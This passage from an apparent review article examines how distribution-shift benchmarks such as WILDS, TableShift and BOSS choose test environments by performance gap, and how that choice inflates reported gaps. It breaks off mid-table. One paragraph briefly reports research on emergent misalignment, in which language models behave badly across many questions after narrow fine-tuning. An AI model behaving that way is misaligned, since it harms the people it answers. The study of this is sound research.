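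ERM learns to rely on the low-frequency part because it is right 85% of the time on average in training. Accuracy falls from 85% in training to 10% in the test environment, a train-to-train gap of 75 points. But a model that relies on the signal that holds everywhere can reach only 75%, so it can't recover 10 of those points. The test-to-test gap has the same problem, because a model trained only on the test environment would learn to reverse the low-frequency signal and score 90%, for a gap of 80 points.

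If the training data include all three environments, the low-frequency part predicts the label correctly only 60% of the time, so the model switches to the high-frequency part. The mixed-to-test gap is 65 points in theory, and Gagnon-Audet and colleagues measured 64.7.

Both benchmarks favour mixed-to-test, but for different reasons. Koh and colleagues see making one model fit every environment mainly as a drawback, because it can understate what training on the test environment would achieve. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues want this constraint because it keeps local shortcuts out of the baseline. The right choice depends on the use. A hospital deciding whether to collect its own training data wants to know how well a local model would score, including any gain from local shortcuts. A researcher comparing methods for unseen hospitals needs to know how well one model could score at every hospital.

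The mixed-to-test gap doesn't always answer the researcher's question either. Gagnon-Audet and colleagues treat the score of a model trained on all environments as an upper bound on attainable performance, but other models can exceed it. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues added an artificial feature to their intensive-care records, a copy of the outcome that was wrong for about 10% of patients in the training regions and 90% in the South. On southern patients, a model trained on the other regions had an AUROC of 0.305, one trained only on southern patients 0.963, and one trained on all regions 0.767. A model trained on the other regions without the artificial feature scored 0.879. The model trained on all regions was evidently still using the misleading feature, so the mixed-to-test gap of 0.46 was smaller than the attainable improvement of 0.57.

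### Rankings that change with the baseline

The results in *WOODS* can be used to rank real environments both ways. In one dataset, a model predicts from brain recordings whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Each environment consists of recordings by one of three research groups. The raw gap below approximates train-to-train by using the pooled model's average accuracy on the other two groups' recordings as the ID score.

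| Held-out dataset | Accuracy when unseen | Accuracy with its data in training | Raw gap (points) | Mixed-to-test gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schalk04 | 63.5% | 76.4% | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Cho17 | 59.3% | 68.1% | 17.1 | 8.7 |
| Lee19 | 70.1% | 76.5% | 2.2 | 6.4 |

Selecting by raw gap would choose Cho17 by a wide margin. However, about half of its gap comes from difficulty, and the drop caused by being unseen in training is largest for Schalk04.

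The four other real datasets that Gagnon-Audet and colleagues tested by holding out each environment in turn give mixed results:

- **Sign language.** Signers 5 and 6 had the lowest accuracy when unseen, at 47.5%, but signers 1 and 2 had the larger mixed-to-test gap, 41.6 points against 32.7.
- **Physical activity.** Accuracy was 62.2% on a Samsung watch and 71.3% on an LG watch, but the gaps were nearly equal, at 18.5 and 18.8 points. The Samsung watch supplied only 370 of the 13,674 recordings, so its "difficulty" may partly be a shortage of training data.
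- **Sleep stages, by age.** The oldest group had the lowest score. Whether the oldest or the youngest group had the largest gap depended on the rule for choosing the final model.
- **Sleep stages, by recording machine.** One machine had both the lowest accuracy, 40.1%, and the largest gap, 23.3 points.

Even in the last case, the raw gap would be about 38 points, so difficulty accounts for nearly 15 of them. The machine may not be the cause of the rest, because its five participants had an average age of 73, while the averages for the other machines were between 26 and 37.

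### The fifth hospital in WILDS

The tumour classifier's 22.9-point gap is between patches from different slides as well as different hospitals. The ID patches come from the same 30 slides as the training patches, while the model has seen nothing from the fifth hospital. That hospital's patches also looked the most distinctive, so a large shift was plausible from the start. But we can't tell from the gap alone how much of it comes from the shift and how much from harder slides.

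Koh and colleagues therefore ran a mixed-to-test check. They moved one of the fifth hospital's ten slides, chosen at random and containing about 6% of the hospital's patches, into the training set. Average accuracy on the other nine slides over ten training runs rose from 71.0% (standard deviation 6.3 points) to 82.9% (9.8 points). The 11.9-point improvement has a standard error of about 3.7 points, which covers only the randomness in training, so a different slide might have helped more or less.

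On those nine slides, the train-to-train gap is 22.2 points. Adding the extra slide to the training data recovers 11.9 of them, which intrinsic difficulty can't explain because the test patches didn't change. The other 10.3 could come from difficulty, the drop in accuracy from moving to new slides, or a shift that one slide is too little data to correct. Koh and colleagues attribute the drop to the shift and consider the 82.9% baseline an underestimate.

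They are probably right, for two reasons. They cite earlier work on a variant of the dataset, built from the same slides, in which altering the stain colours during training closed the gap between hospitals. Zheng and colleagues' classifier, built on pretrained features, also correctly classified 97.3% of the fifth hospital's patches, so the patches can't be very hard for a good enough model.

The fourth hospital had no such check. Accuracy there was 14.6 points higher than at the fifth, partly because of early stopping. The rest of the difference could come from a smaller shift or easier slides. Koh and colleagues note that the choice of held-out hospital can significantly affect performance, and that testing at a single new hospital may not be enough.

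### Two ways of choosing a clinical test site

In the intensive-care data, Zhang and colleagues chose the South as a test site without looking at outcomes, and performance didn't fall there. Earlier transfer results influenced their choice of PadChest, where performance did fall. At each site, they tested an ERM model trained elsewhere and two "oracles" that had access to the test site's training data.

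| Task and test site | AUROC, trained elsewhere | AUROC, trained on the test site only | AUROC, trained on all sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital, South | 0.879 | 0.852 | 0.878 |
| Eight X-ray labels, PadChest | 0.862 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| Pneumonia only, PadChest | 0.718 | 0.841 | 0.812 |

In the South, the model trained only on local patients did worse than the one trained elsewhere, probably because it had less data. The South had 10,827 patients and the three training regions had 18,007. Adding southern patients to the training pool made almost no difference, which is better evidence that there was no shift to correct.

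The local model did better at PadChest even though that dataset has only about 100,000 images, compared with about 441,000 from the two training sites. For pneumonia, the ERM score had a standard deviation of 0.053 over five repetitions, but it still differed from the pooled model's score by 0.094, or nearly four standard errors.

A poor transfer score in earlier work could have meant only that PadChest's X-rays were hard to read. The oracle scores make that unlikely, because models trained on PadChest images do well on PadChest. So using earlier results to inform the choice of test site did identify a real shift. Zhang and colleagues kept the other three X-ray datasets for training and validation, so their results don't include the gap at any other site, and we can't tell from them whether PadChest is typical.

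### Disparities that local training did not reduce

Koh and colleagues found the opposite pattern in records of New York City's "stop-and-frisk" policy. The task was to predict whether a pedestrian whom police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon actually had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations. If distribution shift were the cause, training a model on the worst-affected groups or locations should have reduced these disparities, but it didn't.

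Performance was worst for Black and Hispanic pedestrians, even though they made up more than 90% of the stops. Koh and colleagues, who oppose the policy, suggest that the data are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Black people stopped on suspicion of having a weapon were about a fifth as likely to have one as White people stopped on the same suspicion. If officers stop some people on weaker grounds, the recorded reasons for a stop are less predictive of who is armed, and no training set can supply the missing information. A robustness benchmark built on the group with the largest gap would have left more robust models little room to improve.

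Difficulty was also a problem in a genomics dataset on where regulatory proteins bind to DNA in different cell types. Koh and colleagues usually found a performance gap on unseen cell types. But ID performance varied a lot between splits, and even training on all the cell types didn't give them a model that worked on all of them. These were among their reasons for leaving the dataset out of WILDS.

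### Attributing a drop to kinds of cases

Retraining with local data estimates the size of the shift but not its cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) proposes DISDE, a method that works on an existing model. It needs labelled test cases from the new environment, but fewer than training a new model would require.

Let *P* be the training distribution and *Q* the new one. For a case with features *x*, let *R_P*(*x*) and *R_Q*(*x*) be the model's average error on such cases in each. The two can be compared only for cases that occur in both places, so the method defines a shared distribution *S*, which gives the most weight to cases common in both. Its density is proportional to *pq*/(*p* + *q*), where *p* and *q* are the densities of *x* in the two environments. The rise in error is then the sum of three terms:

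- **harder familiar cases**: E_S[*R_P*] − E_P[*R_P*]
- **changed relationship between features and outcome**: E_S[*R_Q* − *R_P*]
- **unfamiliar cases**: E_Q[*R_Q*] − E_S[*R_Q*]

To estimate *S*, the researcher trains a second classifier to predict which environment a case came from. The cases it can't confidently assign to an environment get the most weight.

In the referral-hospital example, hard cases make up 20% of the training data and 60% of the new data. The shared distribution works out at 64% easy and 36% hard. Error rises from 11% in training to 15.8% on the shared distribution and 23% at the referral hospital. The method attributes 4.8 points to harder familiar cases, 7.2 to unfamiliar ones and nothing to a changed relationship. This is correct, since only the mix of cases differs. (Here "unfamiliar" just means more common in the new data than in the shared distribution.)

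But the three terms don't correspond to shift and difficulty. Suppose the referral hospital also keeps poorer records, so that error on its hard cases is 45% instead of 35%, and no model could do better. Total error rises by 18 points, and the method now attributes 3.6 of them to a changed relationship. Retraining wouldn't remove those 3.6 points, although the attribution could suggest that it would. A mixed-to-test comparison would reveal this, because adding local data wouldn't improve the score. The same ambiguity would arise if the stop-and-frisk records are noisier for some groups.

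Cai and colleagues tested the method on census data with known shifts. A model that predicted employment without education as a feature was 70% accurate in West Virginia, where it was trained, and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the relationship between the features and employment. A new model, trained in West Virginia with education included, was 70% accurate in Maryland.

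They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The method attributed most of the drop to unfamiliar cases, and training on more people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%. When young people were instead overrepresented in the training data, the term for harder familiar cases was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%.

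With images, the answer also depends on the model, even when the test images are the same. Cai and colleagues applied the method to the satellite data in WILDS, using each network's internal features as *x*. For ERM, most of the drop came from changes in the distribution of the features. DANN, which trains a network to make its features look the same in both environments, reduced this part of the drop but increased the part due to a changed relationship between features and labels. It was no more accurate than ERM on the new images.

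Later work has used the method on other problems. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) applies it to a pretrained model for tabular data. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) adapts it to consumer panels simulated by language models, to separate differences in who is on the panel from differences in how similar people respond.

Other researchers want more detail than a few totals for a whole environment. *ShapShift* (2026) calls an earlier decomposition of this kind coarse-grained. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits the change in error into parts due to the features and to the outcomes, then searches for subgroups in which either part is large. A domain expert sets the minimum subgroup size and the minimum change in advance, which limits the search to differences that matter in practice.

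Many benchmarks don't meet these methods' requirements. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) provides confidence intervals, but it needs the features in the two environments to overlap. It doesn't yet handle AUROC, the metric in the clinical tests above, and it can analyse images only through extracted features or concepts.

In medical imaging, the labels can shift as well as the scans. Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts*, studied models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in brain scans, using scans of 53 patients from four centres and outlines by seven annotators. To divide a performance drop between image acquisition and annotation, they estimated the effect of changing each factor before and after the other. They then averaged each factor's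 two effects to get its Shapley value.

When a model trained on one annotator's outlines was tested on another's, differences in annotation accounted for a drop of 7.4 points in Dice score (a measure of the overlap between two outlines), and differences in image acquisition for 1.6. When the model moved to a new centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5 points and annotation for 2.6. A centre with a large drop may therefore have unusual scanners, or just an annotator who draws lesions differently. But these estimates are very uncertain, with spreads of 8.9 around the 7.4 points and 9.1 around the 6.5, and Gordaliza and colleagues have yet to test the method on synthetic data where they know the true causes.

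## Which benchmarks chose their test environments by the size of the gap?

Several published benchmarks include a test environment, or a whole dataset, only if a reference model does worse on it. Their builders use this rule because they can't test whether a remedy closes a gap on a benchmark that doesn't have one. Readers can judge how much the rule exaggerates the typical gap only if the builders also report the candidates they rejected.

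### Keeping the group with the largest drop

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, assembled 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from surveys, hospital records and similar sources. In one task, the model uses a table of features to predict whether a diabetic patient will be readmitted to hospital within 30 days. They included only datasets where well-tuned standard models had a statistically significant shift gap. As worded, this criterion also allows tasks where models do better on the held-out group, but accuracy on that group was lower in all 15.

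An appendix explains how they chose the splits. When they knew of a realistic split that was likely to lower performance, they tried it first. They kept it if XGBoost and LightGBM, two standard methods that combine many decision trees, lost at least 1 point of accuracy. When no split stood out, they took a variable from the research literature, held out each of its values in turn, trained on the rest, and kept the value or values with the largest gap. They continued until they had a realistic split that produced a gap.

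The second procedure runs the same experiments as leave-one-environment-out but includes only the worst result in the benchmark, which makes it a clear case of gap-based selection.

Gardner and colleagues describe such a sweep for only one task, hospital readmission. The data have 21 admission sources, including physician referrals and transfers from other hospitals. They tried "various held-out values" (they don't say how many of the 21) and chose the emergency room, where accuracy was 5.94 points lower than in-distribution, with a standard error of 0.2 points. If 21 sources had no real differences and standard errors of that size, the largest gap would average about 0.4 points, so noise explains very little of this one. The small standard error also implies well over 10,000 test patients, so the gap didn't come from a small, unlucky sample.

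The readmission gap of 5.94 points is the largest among 21 sources, so it doesn't show how well the model does at a typical new source. One would expect a largest gap of about this size if the true gaps varied around zero with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, or around 3 points with a standard deviation of 1.6. Compared with the sources it was trained on, the model does equally well at an average new source in the first case and 3 points worse in the second. The benchmark lists only one gap per task, so a reader can't tell which case is true.

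Gardner and colleagues offer two scenarios for the emergency-room split. In the first, a developer cannot collect data on emergency patients, so the 5.94-point gap is the right figure. In the second, a trained model is used on patients from some new source, so the average gap over sources would be a better guide.

The other 14 gaps may not all come from sweeps, because several of the splits have a rationale that doesn't depend on any model. The diabetes task trains on White non-Hispanic respondents because health studies have often concentrated on White populations. The health-insurance task trains on people without disabilities because some survey methods are likely to miss disabled people.

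Other choices are harder to interpret. Gardner and colleagues give the food-stamps task as an example where any census region might be an equally plausible holdout, which suggests the second procedure, but in the task description they write only that they held out the East South Central region. For the income task, which uses the same survey and regions, they held out New England. Two intensive-care tasks use the same dataset and split it by insurance type, but they held out Medicare patients in one and both Medicare and Medicaid patients in the other. Choosing by gap would explain these differences, but so would other reasons, and they don't explain the choices in the task descriptions.

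### The TableShift gaps against their standard errors

The gaps below are for the better of the two tuned tree models on validation data. Both columns of figures are in percentage points.

| Task | Held-out group | Gap | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer in a tutoring system | 10 schools | 34.49 | 1.1 |
| Repayment of a home-equity loan | Applicants with a risk score below 63 | 22.58 | 2.9 |
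| Public health insurance | People with disabilities | 14.46 | 0.1 |
| Low college completion rate | Six types of institution | 11.16 | 1.0 |
| Death in hospital (intensive care) | Medicare and Medicaid patients | 6.30 | 0.8 |
| Sepsis | Patients in intensive care for over 47 hours | 6.05 | 0.1 |
| Hospital readmission | Emergency-room admissions | 5.94 | 0.2 |
| Childhood lead exposure | Low-income families | 5.12 | 0.5 |
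| Diabetes | Everyone except White non-Hispanic people | 4.48 | 0.1 |
| Hypertension | Overweight and obese people | 4.36 | 0.3 |
| Length of intensive-care stay | Medicare patients | 3.39 | 1.5 |
| Voting | The South | 2.58 | 1.6 |
| Food stamps | East South Central region | 2.39 | 0.2 |
| Unemployment | People without high-school education | 1.28 | 0.1 |
| Income | New England | 1.25 | 0.2 |

Thirteen of the 15 gaps are at least six times their standard error. The other two, for voting and for length of stay, are much less certain.

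The voting gap is 2.58 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 5.7, so on these figures it doesn't meet the benchmark's own requirement of statistical significance. If the true gap were zero and Gardner and colleagues had chosen the South in advance, the measured gap would still pass the 1-point threshold 27% of the time, and would average 2.0 points in those cases. If they had instead compared four regions with no real differences, there would be about a 20% chance of at least one gap as large as 2.58 points.

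The gap for length of stay is 2.3 standard errors from zero, which is significant if Gardner and colleagues picked Medicare in advance. If they picked it because it was the worst of five insurance types, a gap that large would occur by chance about 6% of the time. The gap may be real in either case. But a method that recovers 2 points on one of these tasks may have recovered most of the true gap, or the true gap may have been zero.

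The standard error for the tutoring system also matches the simple formula for about 1,800 independent answers, but those answers are clustered in only ten schools. A gap of 34 points would still be distinguishable from zero if the standard error were several times larger. More importantly, the standard error doesn't account for how Gardner and colleagues picked the ten schools from about 700, and the task description doesn't include their method. If the schools' gaps are normally distributed, the ten largest would average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

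### Changing the variable when the first one shows no gap

Benchmark builders can also select the variable that defines the environments. The sepsis task uses records of over 60,000 intensive-care patients from two hospitals. Gardner and colleagues tried the obvious split, training at one hospital and testing at the other, and found no shift gap. After exploring several alternatives, they split by length of stay, training on patients who had been in intensive care for up to 47 hours and testing on those who had been there longer.

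This choice reflects a sensible scenario, since a hospital might build a model on the first two days of each stay and then go on using it. But the benchmark leaves out the at least as interesting result that a sepsis model kept its accuracy when it moved from one hospital to another. People who deploy clinical models worry about exactly this kind of shift. The finding appears only as a remark in an appendix, while the 6.05-point gap is in the main table.

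Variables that a team tried and abandoned also add to the number of candidates. A team that tries three variables with five values each has 15 candidates rather than five. If the candidates differ only by noise, the expected largest gap rises from 1.16 standard errors to 1.74.

Koh and colleagues chose the split of Amazon reviews in WILDS in a similar way. They treated each user as an environment, so a model learns to predict star ratings from some people's reviews and is tested on other people's. They also tried splitting the reviews by product category and by time, and reported those versions in an appendix on shifts that do not cause performance drops.

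Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, introduced the benchmark WhyShift in 2023 and explain a change of variable more fully. Earlier work on tabular data often treated demographic groups as environments. Liu and colleagues took five such datasets, trained a model on the largest group defined by sex and race, and tested it on the smallest. They measured the result by *relative regret*:

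(error of the model trained elsewhere) / (lowest error attainable with the same kind of model in the test group) − 1.

A model with 20% error on a test group where 16% is attainable has a relative regret of 25%. Like the test-to-test comparison, this measure holds the group's difficulty fixed.

Because the relative regret was small in all five datasets, Liu and colleagues turned mainly to states, cities and years as environments. They also chose these because organizations often train a model where they have plenty of data and deploy it in a new place or a later year, a reason that doesn't depend on performance. They plotted the five small regrets in their first figure, next to the larger ones from their own settings, so readers can see how much larger the change of variable made the shifts look.

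### Admitting only datasets with a drop

Koh and colleagues used the performance gap mainly to decide which datasets, and which ways of splitting them, to include in WILDS. Each dataset needed a shift that substantially lowers performance, a realistic use that experts in the field endorsed, and enough information about its environments to give a method some chance of closing the gap. Within a dataset, they often chose the test environments without using model performance. For example, they drew the wildlife cameras at random.

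Their appendix lists five exclusions. Two are the stop-and-frisk records and the genomics data, where difficulty was a large part of the problem. The others are the alternative splits of the Amazon reviews, a set of driving images (BDD100K) for recognizing objects in new locations, and Yelp reviews split by user and by time.

The Yelp entry illustrates why such lists are worth publishing. The benchmark includes Amazon reviews from new users because accuracy fell on them, and leaves the equivalent Yelp split in the appendix because it caused no appreciable drop. Someone who saw only the ten admitted datasets might conclude that sentiment classifiers generally do worse on new users, but the two entries together suggest that the drop depends on which reviews are used.

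Because the appendix lists excluded datasets, readers can also roughly estimate the average gap across all the datasets considered. For example, if the ten admitted datasets had an average gap of 15 points and the five excluded ones had no gap, the average over all 15 would be 10 points. The estimate can't be exact because the appendix may not list every dataset that Koh and colleagues considered, and the WILDS datasets use different metrics.

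### Scores for the datasets that BOSS rejected

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023) published a score for every candidate dataset for their language benchmark, BOSS, so we can examine their selection much more closely. *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, the paper that introduced BOSS, argues that earlier benchmarks made models look more robust than they were because the test sets were too easy and too similar to the training data. BOSS covers five tasks, each with one training dataset and three OOD test datasets.

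Yuan and colleagues began by collecting candidate datasets for each task and training a reference model on the chosen ID dataset. The model was T5-large, a pretrained language model, except in the task of finding names in text, where they used another model called DeBERTa-large. They then applied three rules:

- take at most one dataset from each source of text, such as Twitter or film reviews;
- drop candidates whose text is too similar to the training data, according to software that turns each dataset into an average vector and compares the vectors;
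- among the rest, prefer the dataset on which the reference model's score falls most.

The first two rules are outcome-blind, and the third selects datasets by the size of the gap. We can separate their effects using the published scores. In the table, the middle column of gaps covers the three chosen datasets plus those rejected mainly because the reference model did too well on them. Scores are accuracies for the first three tasks and F1, which combines precision and recall, for the last two.

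| Task | Candidates | ID score | Average gap, all candidates | Average gap before the third rule | Average gap, three chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews and posts | 6 | 90.9 | 15.9 | 24.7 | 33.5 |
| Toxic comments | 7 | 87.2 | 14.9 | 17.9 | 23.8 |
| Whether one text follows from another | 7 | 89.4 | 26.5 | 31.4 | 43.9 |
| Finding names | 4 | 79.9 | 22.6 | 25.7 | 25.7 |
| Finding answers in a passage | 7 | 93.1 | 28.4 | 32.8 | 42.3 |

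Averaged over the five tasks, the gap is 22 points for all candidates, 26 for those left before the third rule is applied, and 34 for the datasets in BOSS. Selection by gap therefore adds about 7 points, and the outcome-blind rules add about 5. The comparison is partly uneven because several rejected datasets have two possible answers where the training data have three, which makes them easier. Noise is a minor issue because most test sets contain thousands of examples.

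Yuan and colleagues applied the third rule when they chose film reviews for the sentiment task. A model trained on Amazon product reviews got 92.7% right on IMDb and 75.2% on SST, a set of single sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. They chose SST because it had the larger drop and was slightly less similar to the Amazon reviews (34 against 37 on a scale where 100 means identical). Choosing IMDb would have made the task's average gap 27.6 points instead of 33.5. The other two test sets, a Twitter dataset and a set of deliberately difficult sentences, were each the only candidate of their kind, so the size of the gap didn't affect their selection.

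For question answering, Yuan and colleagues left out the candidate that was most out-of-distribution by the measure of similarity that BOSS uses. The training data, SQuAD, consist of questions about Wikipedia passages. SQuAD Shifts applies the same method to text that also includes newspaper articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews, and its passages were the least similar to SQuAD of any candidate, at 43. The model lost only 4 points on it, so Yuan and colleagues excluded it as the least challenging. They kept AdversarialQA, in which people wrote questions designed to defeat a model. The model lost 42 points there, although the passages had a similarity of 96, which makes the dataset hardly out-of-distribution by the same measure.

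Yuan and colleagues made similar exceptions for two other datasets, which they kept even though these were more similar to the training dataset than candidates they had dropped. They explain that all three exceptions derive from the training dataset, so some similarity is natural. All three also have large performance drops, of between 26 and 42 points. Because Yuan and colleagues give no numerical cut-off for similarity, the gap could have influenced even the outcome-blind step, although this does not show that it did.

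BOSS's selection rules did not always lead to the dataset with the largest performance drop. In named entity recognition, the model lost 13 points on CrossNER and 11 on CoNLL, but BOSS includes CoNLL instead of CrossNER because CrossNER comes from Wikipedia, like the training data.

### Featuring a few test environments out of many

WhyShift has 22 settings, each with one source of training data and up to 50 test environments. To illustrate their findings, Liu and colleagues focus on seven settings and show one test environment for each. They picked these seven pairs by hand to represent different mixtures of changes in the features and changes in the relationship between features and outcome. They measure the mixture with DISDE, which starts from a model's drop in performance, so model results influenced the choice even though the largest gap was not the criterion.

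The featured pairs are not typical, by Liu and colleagues' own counts. Twelve of the settings use census data from one state for training and from 50 other places for testing, which makes 600 pairs. XGBoost lost more than 5 points of accuracy in 283 of them, or 47%. The income model trained in California lost that much in 14 of its 50 test places. Its featured test environment is Puerto Rico, where accuracy fell by 10.3 points. That result alone is a poor guide to how the model performs in most other places.

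Full results for all the test environments are in the appendix, so here the selection affects what readers notice more than what they can find out. Liu and colleagues write in the introduction that 169 pairs all had drops of more than 8 points, but according to the appendix, 169 is the total number of pairs in the featured settings with natural shifts. Three of those settings have 50 test environments, one has 13 and two have three, which adds up to 169. The main analysis was then restricted to the pairs with drops above 8 points, so the figures for how often a changed relationship was the main cause describe large drops. Small drops may have a different mix of causes.

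*Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023, last revised in August 2025) is a version of the same work. It expands the testbed to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and increases the number of methods from 22 to 45.

### Selections that carry over from earlier work

A benchmark can contain environments selected by gap even if its builders never looked at a gap. In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) test methods that predict a model's accuracy on new, unlabeled data. They trained or collected 1,444 models and used 29 existing datasets, with different rules for different kinds of data.

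For six datasets with several styles, backgrounds or camera locations, Yu and colleagues hold out each environment or group of environments in turn. For three others, they use only the subgroup with the worst performance. They chose that subgroup in advance from experiments in earlier papers, so their own models' results did not affect the choice. But identifying the worst subgroup in those papers required comparing results.

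Whether this does any harm depends on why the subgroup was the worst. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task is to recognize hair colour, and the test subgroup is mostly blond men. The training data consist mostly of blonde women and black-haired men, so a researcher might well have picked blond men without training a model. But the measured accuracy could still be biased. The test set has 180 images, which gives a standard error of up to 3.7 points. If the earlier experiments used the same images, any sampling error that helped make the subgroup look worst also affects the accuracy that Yu and colleagues measure for new models.

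ODP-Bench also takes six WILDS datasets with their original splits, including the tumour patches from the fifth hospital. Those datasets had already met the requirement of a substantial performance drop, while the driving images and Yelp reviews had not. This selection matters less than it would in a robustness benchmark, because Yu and colleagues mostly score a prediction method by how well it ranks models in order of true accuracy, and an exaggerated average gap needn't change that ranking. But the collection still leans toward shifts that lower accuracy, so it offers less evidence on whether the methods recognize a harmless shift.

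Some BOSS datasets had already been selected at the level of single test items. People wrote the AdversarialQA questions to make particular models fail, and two other BOSS datasets, DynaSent and ANLI, were also built with a model in the loop. Yuan and colleagues then chose among datasets by the errors of another model, so these test sets were selected twice, with different reference models.

The table compares the rules of the five benchmarks.

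| Benchmark | Candidates | Rule | Reference model | Results for rejected candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TableShift | Values of a splitting variable, then other variables if there was no gap | A known split with a gap of at least 1 point, otherwise the largest gap | Tuned XGBoost and LightGBM | A remark that splitting sepsis patients by hospital gave no gap |
| WILDS | Datasets and ways of splitting them | A substantial drop, a realistic use and some prospect of closing the gap | A standard model for each dataset | An appendix with five entries |
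| BOSS | Four to seven datasets per task | A distinct source and dissimilar text, then the largest drop | T5-large, or DeBERTa-large for finding names | Scores for every candidate |
| WhyShift | Up to 50 places or years per setting | Places and years instead of demographic groups, then seven pairs picked to show different kinds of shift | XGBoost | Relative regret for five demographic splits and accuracy for every test environment |
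| ODP-Bench | Existing datasets | Each environment in turn, the original WILDS splits, or the worst subgroup in earlier papers | None of its own, but those of earlier papers carry over | None, since it rejected nothing on the basis of its own results |

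## Which conclusions about robustness can the choice change?

A team that searches for a large gap and finds one has usually learned something about that particular split. Someone who runs an emergency room, for example, can use TableShift's readmission result for emergency-room patients as it stands. Selecting splits by gap is a problem for broader claims, and it weakens some of these much more than others.

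### How common or large failures are

We can't estimate how common large gaps are from splits that were selected by their gap. The readmission gap of about 6 points, for instance, is compatible with an average gap of either zero or 3 points across the 21 admission sources. About one source in six would have a gap above 3 points if the average were zero, and half would if it were 3.

The largest gap is an upper bound on all the gaps the team measured. If the worst of ten hospitals shows a drop of only 1 point, performance fell by at most 1 point at every hospital. Selecting splits by their gap therefore gives better evidence that a model is robust than that it isn't, as long as the team reports how many candidates it tried.

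The same limit applies to test questions. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, and its builders rejected any question that a leading model could answer, according to the University of Sydney (2026). Low scores were therefore almost certain at its release in early 2025, and they couldn't show how often models failed on expert-level questions in general. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a distinction from software engineering between testing to discover faults and testing to estimate reliability. A representative test may find fewer new faults while giving better evidence about ordinary use.

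This problem also arises in research on *emergent misalignment*, in which language models behave badly on a wide range of questions after fine-tuning on one narrow task. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the effect as uneven across evaluation questions. They could also use a model's internal activations on a question before fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. Chance variation in the sampled answers can't be predicted this way, so at least part of the unevenness comes from the questions themselves.

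A team that reports only the questions with the most harmful answers would therefore get a high rate, and much of it could persist when the team samples new answers. But it wouldn't be the rate for a list of questions fixed in advance, and noise can add to the difference when rates are low. If 50 questions each have a true rate of 5% and the team samples 100 answers to each, the highest measured rate will be about 10%.

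### Whether a robustness method helps

Suppose a model is equally accurate at five hospitals. A team holds out each hospital in turn and trains once by ERM each time. The measured accuracies vary with a standard deviation of 3 points, only because of randomness in training. The team picks the hospital with the lowest accuracy. The lowest of five normally distributed values is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so the ERM accuracy there is on average 3.5 points too low. The team then trains a new method that has no effect and tests it at the same hospital. This run was not selected for low accuracy, so the method appears to gain 3.5 points on average.

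It will also beat the baseline five times out of six, because the team has made six runs that differ only by chance, and the last one is the lowest only a sixth of the time. If the team tries ten useless methods, all ten are compared with the same unlucky ERM run, and their average gain is again 3.5 points. If nearly every method in a results table beats ERM by a similar margin, there is reason to suspect that the ERM run was unlucky.

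Rerunning the baseline exposes the problem, because a new ERM run and a method with no effect are statistically the same thing. The new ERM run also "gains" 3.5 points on average. How much of the false gain remains depends on which ERM runs the team uses for the comparison:

| ERM score that the method has to beat | Average gain of a method with no effect (points) |
|---|---|
| The single run used to pick the hospital | 3.5 |
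| Average of five runs, all used to pick the hospital | 1.6 |
| Average of the run used to pick the hospital and four new ones | 0.7 |
| Average of new runs only | 0 |

New runs remove the bias, but the estimate is still uncertain. With five new ERM runs and five runs of the method, the difference has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the team could easily miss a true gain of 2 points.

Training noise of 3 points isn't extreme. With the 6.4 points measured at the fifth hospital in WILDS, picking the worst of five equal hospitals would give a useless method an apparent gain of 7.4 points over a single ERM run, or 2.4 points over a ten-run average used for the choice. (WILDS itself avoids this problem, because Koh and colleagues didn't choose that hospital by its accuracy.)

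Noise from the sample of test patients inflates the measured gap, but it doesn't make an ineffective method appear to help. Suppose training has no randomness, and each hospital has a fixed set of about 140 test patients. With a true accuracy of 85%, measured accuracy also has a standard deviation of 3 points. One hospital looks worst because its sample happens to include many difficult patients, and its measured gap is again 3.5 points too large. But the new method is tested on the same patients, so if it has no effect, it makes the same mistakes and its apparent gain is zero.

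A gap can therefore be badly exaggerated while the comparison between two methods is still fair. But two training runs rarely make mistakes on exactly the same patients, so some of the patient noise becomes a false gain. New ERM runs on the same patients correct for that part too.

### Different verdicts from 21 wheat sessions

Real methods usually have some effect, which can differ between environments. Shuvam and colleagues (2024) reported results for each environment separately in *Domain penalisation for improved Out-of-Distribution Generalisation*, so readers can see how much the choice matters. They trained a detector to find wheat heads in photographs from 18 European imaging sessions and tested it on 21 sessions in Australia and North America. Their method gives more weight to the training sessions where the detector's average loss is highest, and updates these weights after each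 pass through the data.

The gaps are mixed-to-test, so the baseline detector also trained on other photographs from the test regions. Shuvam and colleagues ran every experiment with three random seeds. The table shows six of the 21 sessions. Its gaps are recalculated from the published accuracies because the printed gap for session 30 is wrong.

| Session | Test images | ERM gap (points) | Gap with the new method (points) | Change in accuracy when unseen (points) |
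|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37, United States | 72 | 31.0 | 28.3 | +5.4 |
| 41, United States | 48 | 24.4 | 21.7 | +3.6 |
| 38, United States | 53 | 18.7 | 24.0 | +2.3 |
| 30, Australia | 15 | 15.8 | 22.6 | −0.1 |
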